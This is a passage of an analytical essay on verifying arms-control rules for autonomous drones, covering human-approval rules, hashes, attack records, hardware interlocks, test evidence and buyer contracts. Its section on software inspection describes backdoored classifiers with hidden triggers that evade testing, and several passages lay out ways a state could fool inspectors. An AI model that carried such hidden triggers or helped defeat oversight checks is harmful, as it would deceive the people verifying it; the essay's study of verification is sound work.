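Negotiators would also have to agree on what people must approve. Turkey understands the experts' text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Read broadly, this would mean that an operator who marks the search area has approved every attack inside it, so the example drone would comply even if nobody confirmed its attacks. Collecting more evidence would not let an inspector settle a disagreement over what counts as approval.

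The experts' text contains no ban on targeting people. The ICRC proposed one in August, covering weapons triggered by a person's presence and weapons whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again argues for such a ban. Under the August wording, a drone that attacks a tank and kills its crew does not break the rule, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

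Inspectors could partly check compliance with a ban on targeting people by placing heated dummies and old vehicles on a range, launching a few drones and seeing what they attack. The result would apply only to the software in those drones on that day. Inspectors could also look at warheads, since a charge that pierces armour is less effective against scattered people than one that throws fragments. But armies also use fragmentation warheads against lorries and radars, so banning these warheads would restrict armies much more than a ban on targeting people.

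In war, victims and wreckage would provide evidence of violations. A single dead pedestrian could result from a classifier's mistake. If drones killed forty people in open fields in a month, with no vehicles nearby, the drones' owner would find it hard to blame mistakes, but investigators would still have to show that no human had chosen those targets.

The ICRC also wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that soldiers had used temporarily, since it might be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The restriction would make an inspector's work slightly easier, because a classifier with "bus" among its target categories would by itself suggest a violation.

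*A cap on numbers* avoids most of these questions if it covers all drones of a certain size, autonomous or not, because inspectors then only have to count them. But drones are much easier to hide than the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. If the example drone's crate takes up 0.2 cubic metres, 200 illegal drones take up 40 cubic metres and could fit in one standard 40-foot shipping container, which holds about 67.

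*A cap on range* limits a physical property, which inspectors could estimate from the drone's weight, wings and battery without seeing any software. But the owner could keep larger batteries elsewhere and fit them in wartime. A treaty could make this harder by also limiting the size of the battery compartment, so that the owner would have to rebuild it on every drone before fitting a larger battery.

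*A duty to test* is easy to check if inspectors only have to confirm that testing took place. They could visit the range, watch some flights and check that reports exist. But a state could satisfy them with undemanding tests, such as 300 flights against the same parked tank in good weather. A rival would also have to decide whether to believe the results.

Caps on the number and range of autonomous weapons are the easiest limits to verify. They limit how much harm the weapons can do, but not whether a human decides on each attack. Campaigners care most about rules on that decision or on the targeting of people, both of which depend on software.

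### Why software is difficult to inspect

The example drone has the same camera, computer and classifier in its "confirm before attack" mode as in its autonomous mode. A treaty could require the owner to delete the autonomous mode, but that would remove only the few lines of code that let the drone continue without waiting for confirmation. The remaining software would still fly the drone, recognise tanks and guide the attack.

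Even if inspectors could confirm that those lines were absent, the owner could restore them afterwards. If a technician needs two minutes to load new software onto a drone, four technicians could change all 500 in a little over four hours. Nitze's test requires a state to discover a violation in time to respond, and a neighbour could not strengthen its air defences in four hours. It would therefore have to prepare for this kind of violation as if it had already happened.

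Inspectors could at least detect changes by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single setting in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Inspectors could record the hash of the approved software and compare it with the hash on each drone at the next visit, without seeing the code. This check fails if a drone is rigged to run one program and report the hash of another. Legitimate updates would also change the hash, so if the owner retrained the classifier every month, inspectors would have to approve a new version each time.

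The classifier's owner has a strong military reason to refuse access, even if it has nothing illegal to hide. An enemy with a copy could test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer and paint its tanks with the one that works best, instead of having to discover such a pattern by losing tanks.

Full access might not be enough either, because inspectors could not work out the classifier's rule for recognizing tanks from its numerical settings. They could test it on many images, but a dishonest owner might have trained it to behave differently when an image contains a certain signal. For example, it could ignore people unless a small symbol appears in a corner of the image, and the drone's other software could add that symbol in wartime. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions,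 a developer can plant a trigger that nobody could find in any feasible time by testing the classifier on images. For certain simple kinds of network, even someone who can read all the settings could not find it.

The result from Goldwasser and colleagues means that inspectors could not treat clean test results as proof that no hidden trigger exists. They did not show that every hidden trigger is undetectable, and someone who cheats carelessly might leave plenty of clues.

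### Drawing a violator without recognising it

These obstacles make sampling less effective. In the earlier example, inspectors examine 20 of 100 drones, and 10 of the 100 break a rule. If the inspectors recognise only one in ten of the violators they examine, their chance of finding any falls from about 90% to about 18%.

The sample contains two violators on average. If it contains exactly two, the chance of missing both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Averaged over every number of violators the sample could contain, the chance of missing them all is 82%.

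Even if the inspectors examined all 100 drones, including the ten violators, they would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing every violator. Their 65% chance of detecting at least one would be lower than the 90% chance they had when examining only 20 drones for a visible violation, such as an illegally large warhead.

How much repeated visits help depends on whether each examination is an independent attempt. If it is, and each visit has an 18% chance of discovering a violation, inspectors would need 12 visits to have at least a 90% chance. But the 10% may instead be the chance that the inspectors' method works on the owner's particular trick. A method that doesn't work will fail on every drone at every visit, so the overall chance of detection can't exceed 10%, however many visits the inspectors make.

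Inspectors could also accuse an innocent owner. Suppose their method flags 10% of violating drones and wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones. In a sample with two violators and 18 compliant drones, it would flag 0.2 violators and 0.9 compliant drones on average, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones by more than four to one. Negotiators could reduce false accusations by requiring a second, more thorough examination of every flagged drone, as the INF Treaty did by having a missile canister opened when its neutron reading was too high. However, nobody has an equivalent examination for software.

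### Recording every attack

Inspectors could examine what people did with the weapon instead of examining its software, as the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would record each attack to show that an accountable person had controlled it, and cryptography would prevent the state from altering the record later.

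In the drone example, the control station would save the picture that the operator saw, the time, and the command that approved the attack. It would calculate a hash of this record and send only the hash to the treaty organisation. If someone claimed a year later that a drone had attacked a bus by itself, the organisation would ask for the record, calculate its hash and compare it with the one it received at the time of the attack. If the state had edited the record, the hashes would differ.

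This arrangement suits a rule on human approval because it deals with the approval itself. The state can keep its code secret and delay showing pictures until they no longer have military value. Jamming is less of a problem than for a flight recorder on the drone, because the approval takes place at the control station. If a human approved the attack, the station should have a record of it.

The records could also show whether operators considered each target before approving it. An operator who approved 40 targets in one minute would have spent an average of a second and a half on each, and an inspector could reasonably question whether that person had made a decision about them.

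A state might not record all its autonomous attacks. Inspectors could check for this if they learned of some attacks independently, for instance from wreckage. If the state failed to record 5% of its attacks and inspectors asked for the records of 50 randomly chosen attacks, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one record missing. In practice, the sample would not be random, because an attacked country would choose which cases to report, and the state could deny that a wrecked drone was its own.

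False records are a more serious weakness. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the state sent the hash, but the record can be false from the start. The state could program the control station to approve every target automatically, wait a plausible few seconds each time and save the result as a human decision. Preventing this would require a recording device that both sides trusted, perhaps with a camera pointed at the operator. They could build and check it as they would an information barrier. Thousands of such devices near a front line would be much harder to protect than one in a weapons store.

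The proposal also works only after an attack. It could expose and perhaps deter unlawful use, but it would not show that a state was preparing to switch all its drones to autonomous mode on the first day of a war.

### Checking the hardware

Mittelsteadt's 2021 brief focuses on the narrower question of whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could control. Inspectors don't have to understand what a classifier has learned if they can establish that it has no control over the weapon's charge.

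In the example drone, the only wire to the explosive charge could pass through a simple chip that allows detonation only after it receives a coded message from the operator's station. The classifier could outline tanks and steer the drone, but it could not produce the code. Inspectors could open a few drones, trace the wire and test the chip, which is simple enough for engineers to verify completely. If the treaty required the chip in every drone, any drone without one would be a violation, whatever its software did.

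The owner has two obvious ways round this. It could make the control station send the code automatically, which brings back the problem of false records. It could also run a second wire past the chip after the inspection. A seal would reveal the rewiring if inspectors saw the drone again, but using the drone in an attack would destroy the evidence. Still, rewiring takes longer than loading a file. At an hour per drone, four technicians would need 125 hours to rewire 500 drones, compared with about four hours to change the software. They would also have to open every drone, which would give intelligence agencies more activity to detect.

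Mittelsteadt also considers whether an inspector might infer what a processor is doing from the electromagnetic signals it gives off. In a quiet laboratory, such signals could perhaps reveal that a drone's computer was running a neural network. That would show a violation of a ban on any AI in a weapon, but not of a rule requiring human approval, because a permitted drone also runs a neural network when it outlines tanks for its operator.

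### Controls from training to use

Reinhold and colleagues look for possible controls at every stage of a system's life cycle: collecting data, training a model, testing it, installing it in a weapon and using it. Each stage offers something to check, so inspections could begin long before installation. For example, an inspector who found 50,000 aerial photographs with individual soldiers labelled as targets would have good evidence of a plan to target people, without reading any of the model's numerical settings.

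Several weak checks can together give inspectors a much better chance of discovering a violation. If they had a 20% chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, they would have a 59% chance overall. But a state that wanted to cheat would run a separate programme in secret at every stage, with its own data, computers and staff. The declared programme would pass every check, just as the declared SS-23 missiles passed while 72 undeclared ones were in Eastern Europe.

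Training is particularly easy to hide for a weapon like the example drone, because one good gaming computer can do it in a few hours, and no satellite or electricity meter would reveal that computer. A medium-sized image classifier needs about 25 billion arithmetic operations to learn from one photograph once, so going through 100,000 photographs 50 times takes about 10^17 operations. Training the largest language models takes more than 10^25, at least 100 million times as many.

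Training data are harder to conceal if a state has to collect them with thousands of flights, but it could still label the aerial photographs in secret. Many of these photographs also have peaceful uses. A rescue service needs aerial photographs of people so that its drones can find lost hikers, and an army could use the same photographs to train the AI in its weapons.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

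*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) suggests choosing rules that outsiders can verify more easily. States could restrict a weapon's physical features, its observable behaviour, or the computing hardware that AI depends on. They could also accept intrusive inspections, though these could expose military secrets, and the software could be updated afterwards.

Suppose a treaty banned all uncrewed aircraft that carry more than 10 kilograms of explosive and fly further than 100 kilometres. Inspectors could check both limits without determining whether a person or software chooses the targets. But the treaty would ban aircraft whose operators approve every attack as well as those that select targets autonomously. It also would not cover small autonomous drones. Armies are buying those by the tens of thousands, so negotiators would struggle to get governments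 to accept a limit low enough to include them.

Rules about behaviour are attractive because rivals can watch for violations without access to the weapon. States could agree that no armed drone may fly within 20 kilometres of a certain border. Radar would show whether a drone had entered this zone, but not whether a person had steered it there. Such a rule could prevent dangerous encounters in peacetime, but it would not protect civilians once a war had begun.

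Limits on computing hardware are better suited to large AI systems than to drones. A classifier like the example drone's can run on the kind of processor found in a mobile phone, and a treaty cannot realistically control all such processors. A ban on more powerful chips inside weapons might keep large models off drones until developers made the models smaller.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published in 2025 by a group at Oxford, has the same limitation for weapons. It deals mainly with agreements on advanced AI, which requires large numbers of specialised chips. Data centres full of these chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide, so inspectors could start with them. This could help inspectors check military systems that depend on data centres, such as a large language model that plans operations.

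Even there, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. A model that summarises intelligence reports and a model that ranks targets may use the same chips in much the same way. An electricity meter could show how much computing took place but not its purpose. Few governments would let a rival read their officers' questions to the model.

### When a better inspection makes verification worse

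Each proposal improves one part of arms control verification. Daley argued in 2026 that improving one part can worsen another, so negotiators cannot judge a method on its own.

Suppose the inspectors in the drone sampling example obtain the right to study the software closely, which raises their chance of recognising a violator from one in ten to one in two. The owner, worried about its secrets, agrees to this for only four drones instead of 20. The inspectors' chance of discovering a violation rises only from 18% to 19%, although the owner has revealed much more information.

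More detailed records of attacks make a false approval harder to stage, but they also reveal more about where the operators sit, what their cameras can see and how they choose targets. A state might respond by allowing access to the records after ten years instead of one, which would be too late for anyone to act on the evidence.

A more sensitive method can also raise more false alarms. If governments receive several mistaken accusations a year, they may stop taking any of them seriously and fail to respond to a real violation of the treaty. Better methods can still be useful, but a developer who announces a higher detection rate should also state how many drones the inspectors could examine, what the host would have to reveal and how often the method would wrongly flag a compliant state.

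### What new methods would have to do

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls on AI researchers to help build new verification methods. The appeal makes sense because diplomats discussing software need technical advice, including from people who know how to defeat the proposed checks. Physicists gave nuclear negotiators similar help in finding out what a detector could measure through a closed canister.

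*Zero-knowledge proofs*, a promising line of research, would let a state prove that a statement about a secret file is true without revealing the file's contents. The drone's owner could give inspectors a hash of its classifier. The inspectors would then choose 1,000 test images, and the owner would prove that the classifier with that hash gives certain answers, such as "no attack" for all 400 images of people. The inspectors would never see the classifier's numerical settings. Researchers have produced such proofs for image classifiers, but the calculations take far longer than running the classifier itself.

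With the proof, inspectors would not have to trust the owner's report of those 1,000 answers. The proof would not reveal a hidden trigger that none of the images contained, or show that the drones at the base were running the same classifier. To check the drones, inspectors would still need hardware that accurately reports what it runs and that the owner cannot secretly replace. Such hardware seems to be the most important thing still missing, since hashes, attack records and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on it.

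Researchers could test a proposed method with an exercise. One team would secretly install forbidden software on ten of 100 drones, using any method it chose. Another team would inspect all 100 under the treaty's rules and report which ones it suspected. Several exercises would give negotiators an estimate of the recognition rate, which nobody yet knows. The 10% in the sampling example is an assumption.

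### Rules without inspectors

Governments can agree on limits before these methods are ready, because even a treaty without inspections sets a norm, a shared standard of what is acceptable. For example, the CCW's 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but it has no system of inspections. As far as is publicly known, no army has since used such weapons on a large scale.

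A norm works partly through people inside the state. A government that has signed a ban cannot openly order the banned weapon, train ordinary units to use it or advertise it for export. Its lawyers can refuse approval, and companies may decline the work. Each of these obstacles increases the number of people who could reveal cheating. In states that intend to comply, a clear rule also settles what engineers should build.

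The comparison with blinding lasers is limited, because armies that renounced those weapons still had many other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomy gives a drone a large advantage whenever jamming cuts its link to the operator. A state that kept its promise to require human approval could lose hundreds of drones in a week to an enemy that did not, and it could remove that disadvantage just by changing its software. The pressure to abandon the norm would therefore be greatest during fighting, when the norm is meant to protect people.

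A ban on targeting people might work somewhat better, because violations leave victims whom doctors, journalists and investigators can examine. But armies would have to give up a useful capability. Both sides in Ukraine use drones against individual soldiers every day, and some commanders will want drones that can keep doing so when jammed.

The ban on anti-personnel landmines shows that a norm can achieve a lot and still weaken. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks and can ask one another for explanations, and campaigners publish a yearly survey. States have destroyed tens of millions of mines under the treaty. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. They announced this publicly and gave the required six months' notice. An army could abandon a rule on human approval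 in an afternoon without announcing it, and neighbouring countries might not find out until its first attack.

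## Whether test results can serve as evidence of compliance

Armies already collect a lot of evidence about their weapons for their own use. If a state could hand over its test records to show that it complied with a treaty, inspectors would need less access and fewer new devices. How far this could work depends on what engineering verification and arms control verification have in common.

| | Engineering verification | Arms control verification |
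|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | The army that will use the weapon, or its supplier | The other parties to the treaty |
| What do they judge? | One type of weapon, in one version | Everything the state has and does that the treaty covers |
| Against what standard? | A specification, which the army can change | A treaty, which no party can change alone |
| Who controls the evidence? | Mostly the people asking | Mostly the state under examination |
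| May the other side cheat? | A supplier may flatter its results, but the army can repeat the tests | Yes, and the procedure has to allow for it |
| What does a wrong answer cost? | A weapon that fails in combat or kills the wrong people | A rival's secret advantage, or a false accusation that wrecks the treaty |

An army that doubts its supplier's figures can take 50 drones from the warehouse and fly them, but a foreign government has to ask for the drones from their owner, who may be hiding something. An army can also rewrite or waive a requirement it finds too strict, while a treaty member cannot excuse itself from a limit.

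### Three cases

Suppose a treaty bans drones that attack people, and a state builds a version of the example drone to attack soldiers. The specification requires it to recognise 95 of every 100 soldiers, and it recognises 98. The drone passes engineering verification, and the better it performs, the more clearly its owner is violating the treaty. The test report would prove the violation, so the owner will not give it to inspectors. Test records are generally better at proving a violation than at proving compliance, because a single report on a drone built to attack soldiers is enough to prove a violation, but even a hundred reports on drones built to attack tanks would not show that the state has no other kind.

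Another state owns a drone that the treaty permits, but it recognises only 70 of every 100 armoured vehicles. The weapon is poor, but the state has broken no rule, and the drone still counts towards its limit of 500. The case is less clear if the drone fails by attacking people. Suppose that in 200 test flights it dives twice at a group of dummies because it mistakes them for a vehicle. This is a malfunction under a ban on weapons whose target profile represents a person, but it could be a violation under a ban on weapons that attack people. The second ban would have to set a limit on such mistakes, and inspectors would then need the engineers' error rate.

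If a treaty required states to test their weapons, as none yet does, a test report would be direct evidence of compliance, but the treaty's wording would determine what the report had to contain. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS wrote that states "should" ensure that people understand the capabilities and limitations of autonomous weapons, partly through testing and realistic simulations. A state could meet the literal wording of this standard with an unreliable drone if it understood the drone's limitations, for example because tests had shown that the drone mistook 40% of buses for tanks.

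An earlier, stricter draft required the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked the experts to restore that requirement, which would make a state show good results as well as a finished test. *Box IV* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also objected to the simulations. It argued that they can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, meaning systems that always respond to the same input in the same way. Determinism is the wrong place to draw the line, because the example drone's classifier is deterministic and can still respond unexpectedly to a new image.

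### Five premises

The argument that a state's own test records can show others that it complies needs five premises:

1. The tests were rigorous enough to reveal a violation.
2. The records are authentic.
3. The version that the state tested is the version in service.
4. The tests measured what the treaty limits.
5. The state can show the records without exposing its weapon's weaknesses.

Even if all five hold, the conclusion covers only the drones that the records describe, and a state may have others.

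Test results are weaker evidence of compliance when the weapon's owner chooses the tests, because it can choose easy ones, or run many and show only the best. Suppose a drone fails 20% of the time. Its chance of completing 20 varied simulated missions in a row is about 1%. But if a computer ran a hundred such series overnight, the chance of at least one perfect series would be 69%. The owner could then present 20 genuine successes, which would normally rule out a failure rate above 13.9% at 95% confidence. A treaty could require the owner to register each series in advance and report every result. Since the owner might still rehearse in private, rivals would also have to set some of the missions and reveal them only on the day of the test. These rules would catch careless testing and simple cheating, but a classifier with a well-hidden trigger would still pass.

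The second premise is weak because a false record is easy to make. A state could invent 300 successful flights in an afternoon. The value of a record therefore depends on how much more likely an honest state is to produce it than a cheating one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner complies. An honest owner would produce a clean record 95% of the time, and a cheating owner, who can forge one, 90% of the time. After the rival has seen a clean record, the probability of compliance is

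(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71

The record has raised the probability of compliance by about one percentage point. If foreign observers had watched the flights and kept copies of the data, a cheating owner might produce a clean record only 30% of the time, and the same record would raise the probability to 88%.

### What a hash can show

The third premise is weak because the drones in service may run different software from the software tested, and then even genuine results are of little use. Cryptographic hashes can partly solve this problem. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so in practice two different files never produce the same one. If a test report gives the hash of the tested software, and the software on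 a drone in the warehouse has the same hash, the report applies to that drone's software.

Inspectors can use hashes to check that two files are identical, but not to learn what the software does. The hash of a classifier that ignores people looks as random as the hash of one that targets them. Comparing hashes also doesn't reveal how similar two programs are, so when the hashes don't match, inspectors learn only that they need to ask what has changed.

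A matching hash can also mislead inspectors if it covers too few files. The score above which the drone attacks and the "confirm before attack" setting may be stored separately from the classifier, so two drones with the same classifier could behave quite differently. The hash therefore has to cover every file that affects an attack. Even then, it cannot detect hardware differences such as a scratched lens or a cheaper camera. The inspectors also have to trust whatever device reports the hash.

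Hashes can also reveal later changes to test reports, as in the proposal for recording attacks, but a rival could work out the contents of a very short report from its hash. If the report contained only the word "pass" or "fail", the rival could calculate the hash of each word and see which one matched the report's hash. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to each report before calculating its hash.

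### Relevant tests and secret weaknesses

The fourth premise is often false, because armies test whether a weapon does what they want, and treaties restrict things they might want. The example drone's test records mostly cover its performance against tanks. They don't show how many drones the state owns, whether it has another version that attacks people, or whether an operator will approve each attack in a war. Engineers could add tests designed for the treaty, such as flights over dummies. These would help check compliance with limits on the drone's capabilities, but would hardly help with rules on how its crew uses it.

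Secrecy, the subject of the fifth premise, makes all the others harder to establish. A convincing record would list the conditions of each flight, and an enemy could learn from it that the drone finds 97% of tanks in the open but only 40% under netting. The Pentagon gave a similar reason for taking down its public test reports. A rival that learns how well a drone works may also decide to buy more drones of its own. To reduce these risks, the owner could show only totals, the tests that bear on the treaty, or a summary by neutral experts, but any of these would make the record harder to check.

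For a suitable rule, all five premises can come close to holding. Suppose a treaty requires every autonomous drone to switch itself off within 40 minutes of launch, much as the December draft proposed limits on duration and mechanisms for self-deactivation. Inspectors pick 59 drones at random from the owner's stock and time their flights over an empty range. If all 59 switch off in time, the inspectors can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the declared drones would do so. They will have seen a relevant test of drones in service without learning anything about camouflage. But the test records were supposed to make such an inspection unnecessary, and the owner could load different software the next day.

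### What experts from rival states agreed on

Because test results are sensitive, most proposals for cooperation concern how states test. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on a white paper, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The paper describes nearly two years of *track 2* talks, in which academics and former officials meet without representing their governments.

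The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, contains 22 practices. CNAS's summary replaces "TEVV" with "test and evaluation" throughout, which happens to avoid the misunderstanding that Verbruggen's chapter title warns against. Ten practices concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and confidence between states. Among other things, the experts agreed that

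- test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those of real use, and someone should keep track of where the data came from and who has held them
- armies should test a system again before every move to a different operational environment
- testers should check whether operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions
- systems that keep learning in the field need special care, because they may end up in states that nobody has tested
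- until states have more experience, they should respond to unknown effects with "caution, pause, and review".

Some of these practices are stricter than current American policy. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, which is nearly the opposite of the last practice on this list.

Other practices lack the numerical limits an engineer would want. For example, the errors of generative AI in weapon control systems must stay "within negligible limits", but each army has to specify those limits. One army could accept one mistaken attack in 100 and another could accept one in 100,000, and both would be following the white paper.

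The practice closest to arms control verification concerns "high consequence incidents" involving military AI. The experts suggested that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating these incidents, including whether an investigation should extend beyond the country concerned and what access investigators should have to secret information. The 22 practices do not include exchanging the test results of a particular weapon, letting others watch its tests or admitting inspectors. The experts left governments to consider whether any practice should become binding and how to enforce it. These omissions probably made the agreement possible, but they also mean that a government could adopt all 22 practices and give its rivals almost nothing to check.

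The agreement binds no government, but officials could take it up. In May 2026 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By then, Tsinghua University's security centre and the Brookings Institution had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Test methods would be an easier subject for the official talks than limits on weapons, because neither side gains from an accident with its own drones.

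### The Political Declaration

Governments had already made some promises about testing in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to a Defense Department article on the 315th Airlift Wing's website. Its ten measures include rigorous testing throughout a system's life, explicit and well-defined uses, and senior review of applications with serious consequences.

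One measure in the Declaration, quoted in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), is that military AI should have methods and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". "Their" refers to the states that own the systems. Under this measure, French officers can audit a French drone, but neither a British ally nor a rival gains any right to see the results. The Declaration therefore calls for good engineering but does not provide for arms control verification.

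It has also lost much of its political support. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but that the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported.

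The REAIM summits, a separate series, have also lost support. At the third summit, in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending agreed to a declaration, while the United States and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements later that month, compared with more than 60 for the document from the second summit.

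China's reluctance has a different basis from America's. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Chinese scholar named Jin attributes it to vague principles and to the fear that the rules would lock in Western states' early lead. Strict testing standards could have that effect, because only a rich army can afford thousands of trial flights. That fear is a fair reason to share test ranges and data, but it is a weak justification for leaving "responsible use" undefined.

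An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Washington to build on the Declaration and share good testing practice with Japan, South Korea, Australia and NATO members. Sharing this practice could well prevent accidents when allied drones fly in the same airspace. It would do less to verify compliance, since the hidden weapons the United States fears are not those of its allies.

### Publishing how a state tests

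A state may also want its rivals to know how carefully it tests. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic start from the *security dilemma*, in which one state's new weapons make others feel less safe, leading them to arm too. With AI, the danger is that states will rush weapons into service before testing them. Outsiders cannot see what a weapon's software can do, so each state tends to assume the worst about its rivals.

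Regan and Davidovic propose *confidence-building measures*, which Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, describes as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states. In the first of five steps, states would publicly commit to fielding only lawful and reliable weapons. They would then agree on definitions, exchange information, develop common norms and eventually allow some inspection, for example by letting outsiders watch a weapon operate without seeing its algorithms. In the information exchange, each state would describe in general terms how it assesses its weapons, without giving technical details. The United States already does something similar with legal weapons reviews, disclosing the procedure but not the reviews of particular weapons.

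Whether this can work depends on what a state would do if it knew that its rival was testing properly. Suppose each of two states chooses between testing and rushing, and the outcomes have the following values for the first state:

| | The rival tests | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The first state tests** | 4 | 1 |
| **The first state rushes** | 3 | 2 |

If the first state thinks the rival will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 2 + *p*. Testing is better when *p* is more than one half, so information that raised *p* from 40% to 60% would change the state's decision. But if a lead of a few months could win a war, rushing against a rival that tests might be worth 5 instead of 3. Rushing would then be worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is always more than 1 + 3*p*, so no information about the rival's tests would change the state's decision.

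Regan and Davidovic point out that states ordinarily have good reason to test their weapons, because they want to control them. That fits the values in the table. Hegseth's policy of accepting more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations suggests that some governments may view testing differently.

The article also describes public commitments to careful testing as a "costly signal". But publishing a procedure costs little, and a state that plans to ignore it can publish it as easily as one that plans to follow it. The main expense is the test flights. Germany's planned HX-2 order comes to about €60,000 per drone, including simulators and training equipment, so 300 one-way flights would cost about €18 million. If a state announced that every new version had to complete 300 flights, and its rivals detected only ten by satellite and radar, they would have good reason to doubt the announcement.

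In the 2024 white paper, experts suggested that states consider publishing the criteria they use to decide how rigorous testing must be and to judge how serious an accident could be. This practice is useful because a rival can compare the published criteria with what it observes, without seeing any test results.

Sharing methods carries a risk, as Regan and Davidovic acknowledge. A state that explains how to confine an autonomous weapon to a set area, or how to shut it down safely, may help an adversary build a better one. The state has to weigh that risk against the danger of facing an adversary whose weapons are unreliable. Sharing methods of shutting a weapon down seems clearly worth the risk, because a rival's drone that cannot be shut down endangers everyone near it, and knowing how to shut it down adds little to its power.

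### Conditions set by buyers

Many states buy their drones abroad and can refuse to pay for them. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a proposal by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah to use this power in Africa, where governments often have only the supplier's description of how a weapon selects targets and when it holds fire. The article cites a 2025 study that identified 167 uncrewed aircraft systems with autonomous features acquired by the African Union and 19 African countries between 2000 and 2024.

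Under the proposal, African governments would agree on common contract terms. Suppliers would have to declare a weapon's autonomous functions and targeting limits, give access to test evidence, and report incidents and important changes. The buyer would have the weapon checked at delivery and after updates, and could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. Regional assessors would examine sensitive systems under controlled access. The proposal cites the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for sharing such work.

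Most of the five premises are easier to satisfy in a sale than between rivals. The buyer can write tests of what it cares about into the contract. It also has the drones, so it can repeat any test it doubts. A supplier may show a customer results that it would never show an enemy, although it will hesitate if that customer might fight another of its customers.

Sharing the trials would save a lot of money. If ten armies each flew 300 trials of the example drone, at €60,000 per drone, they would use up drones worth €180 million. A single shared series of 300 would cost €18 million, or €1.8 million per army. Each army would still need some flights of its own, because a drone that does well over the Sahel may not do well over the forests of the Congo.

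The main weakness of using contracts to obtain test evidence is that buyers may lack bargaining power. Turkey controls nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*. A supplier in that position can reject a small customer's conditions, and a government losing a war may not insist on them. Common terms among buyers would help, provided that none accepted weaker terms to get its drones sooner. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) also gives suppliers some guidance, but it is voluntary, so a contract is the surer way to get test evidence.

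Such contracts protect the buyer from a bad drone, but not the people the buyer might use it against. A government that wanted drones to attack protesters could write that into the specification, and the assessors would find that the drones met it. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, proposes starting with an African charter banning fully autonomous lethal systems that select targets without meaningful human control, followed by licences for importing AI surveillance technology.

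The two proposals would work well together. If the charter banned certain functions, the regional assessors could look for them while checking a delivery, when they would have the supplier's test evidence and the right to fly the drones. They would be doing engineering verification and arms control verification at the same time. This would work only for imported weapons, and only if the assessors reported to the region as well as to the buyer.

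### Testing in place of limits

Campaigners have reason to worry that governments will offer good testing as an alternative to restrictions. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia welcomed the experts' report and its measures to reduce risk, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Turkey said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. A rule on how to test autonomous weapons also implies that states may have them.

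In 2023, critics could describe the Political Declaration as a way for the United States to look responsible without accepting a treaty. By 2026, the United States had let the Declaration's process lapse and still opposed a treaty. States that refuse limits may also refuse testing commitments, in which case campaigners gain nothing by opposing those commitments.

The value of a commitment to test depends largely on whether a bad result has consequences. An army that promises only to test its drones can find that they attack buses and field them anyway. If it instead announces that each drone will need an operator's confirmation to attack until it has passed 11,400 different non-target vehicles without a false alarm, it has set a limit that other states could hold it to. They could also ask to watch the tests.

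Testing cannot resolve some objections. The ICRC opposes weapons that target people regardless of how often the weapons make mistakes, so it would still reject a drone that never confused a soldier with a civilian. A neighbouring state may fear the drone more with every test it passes.
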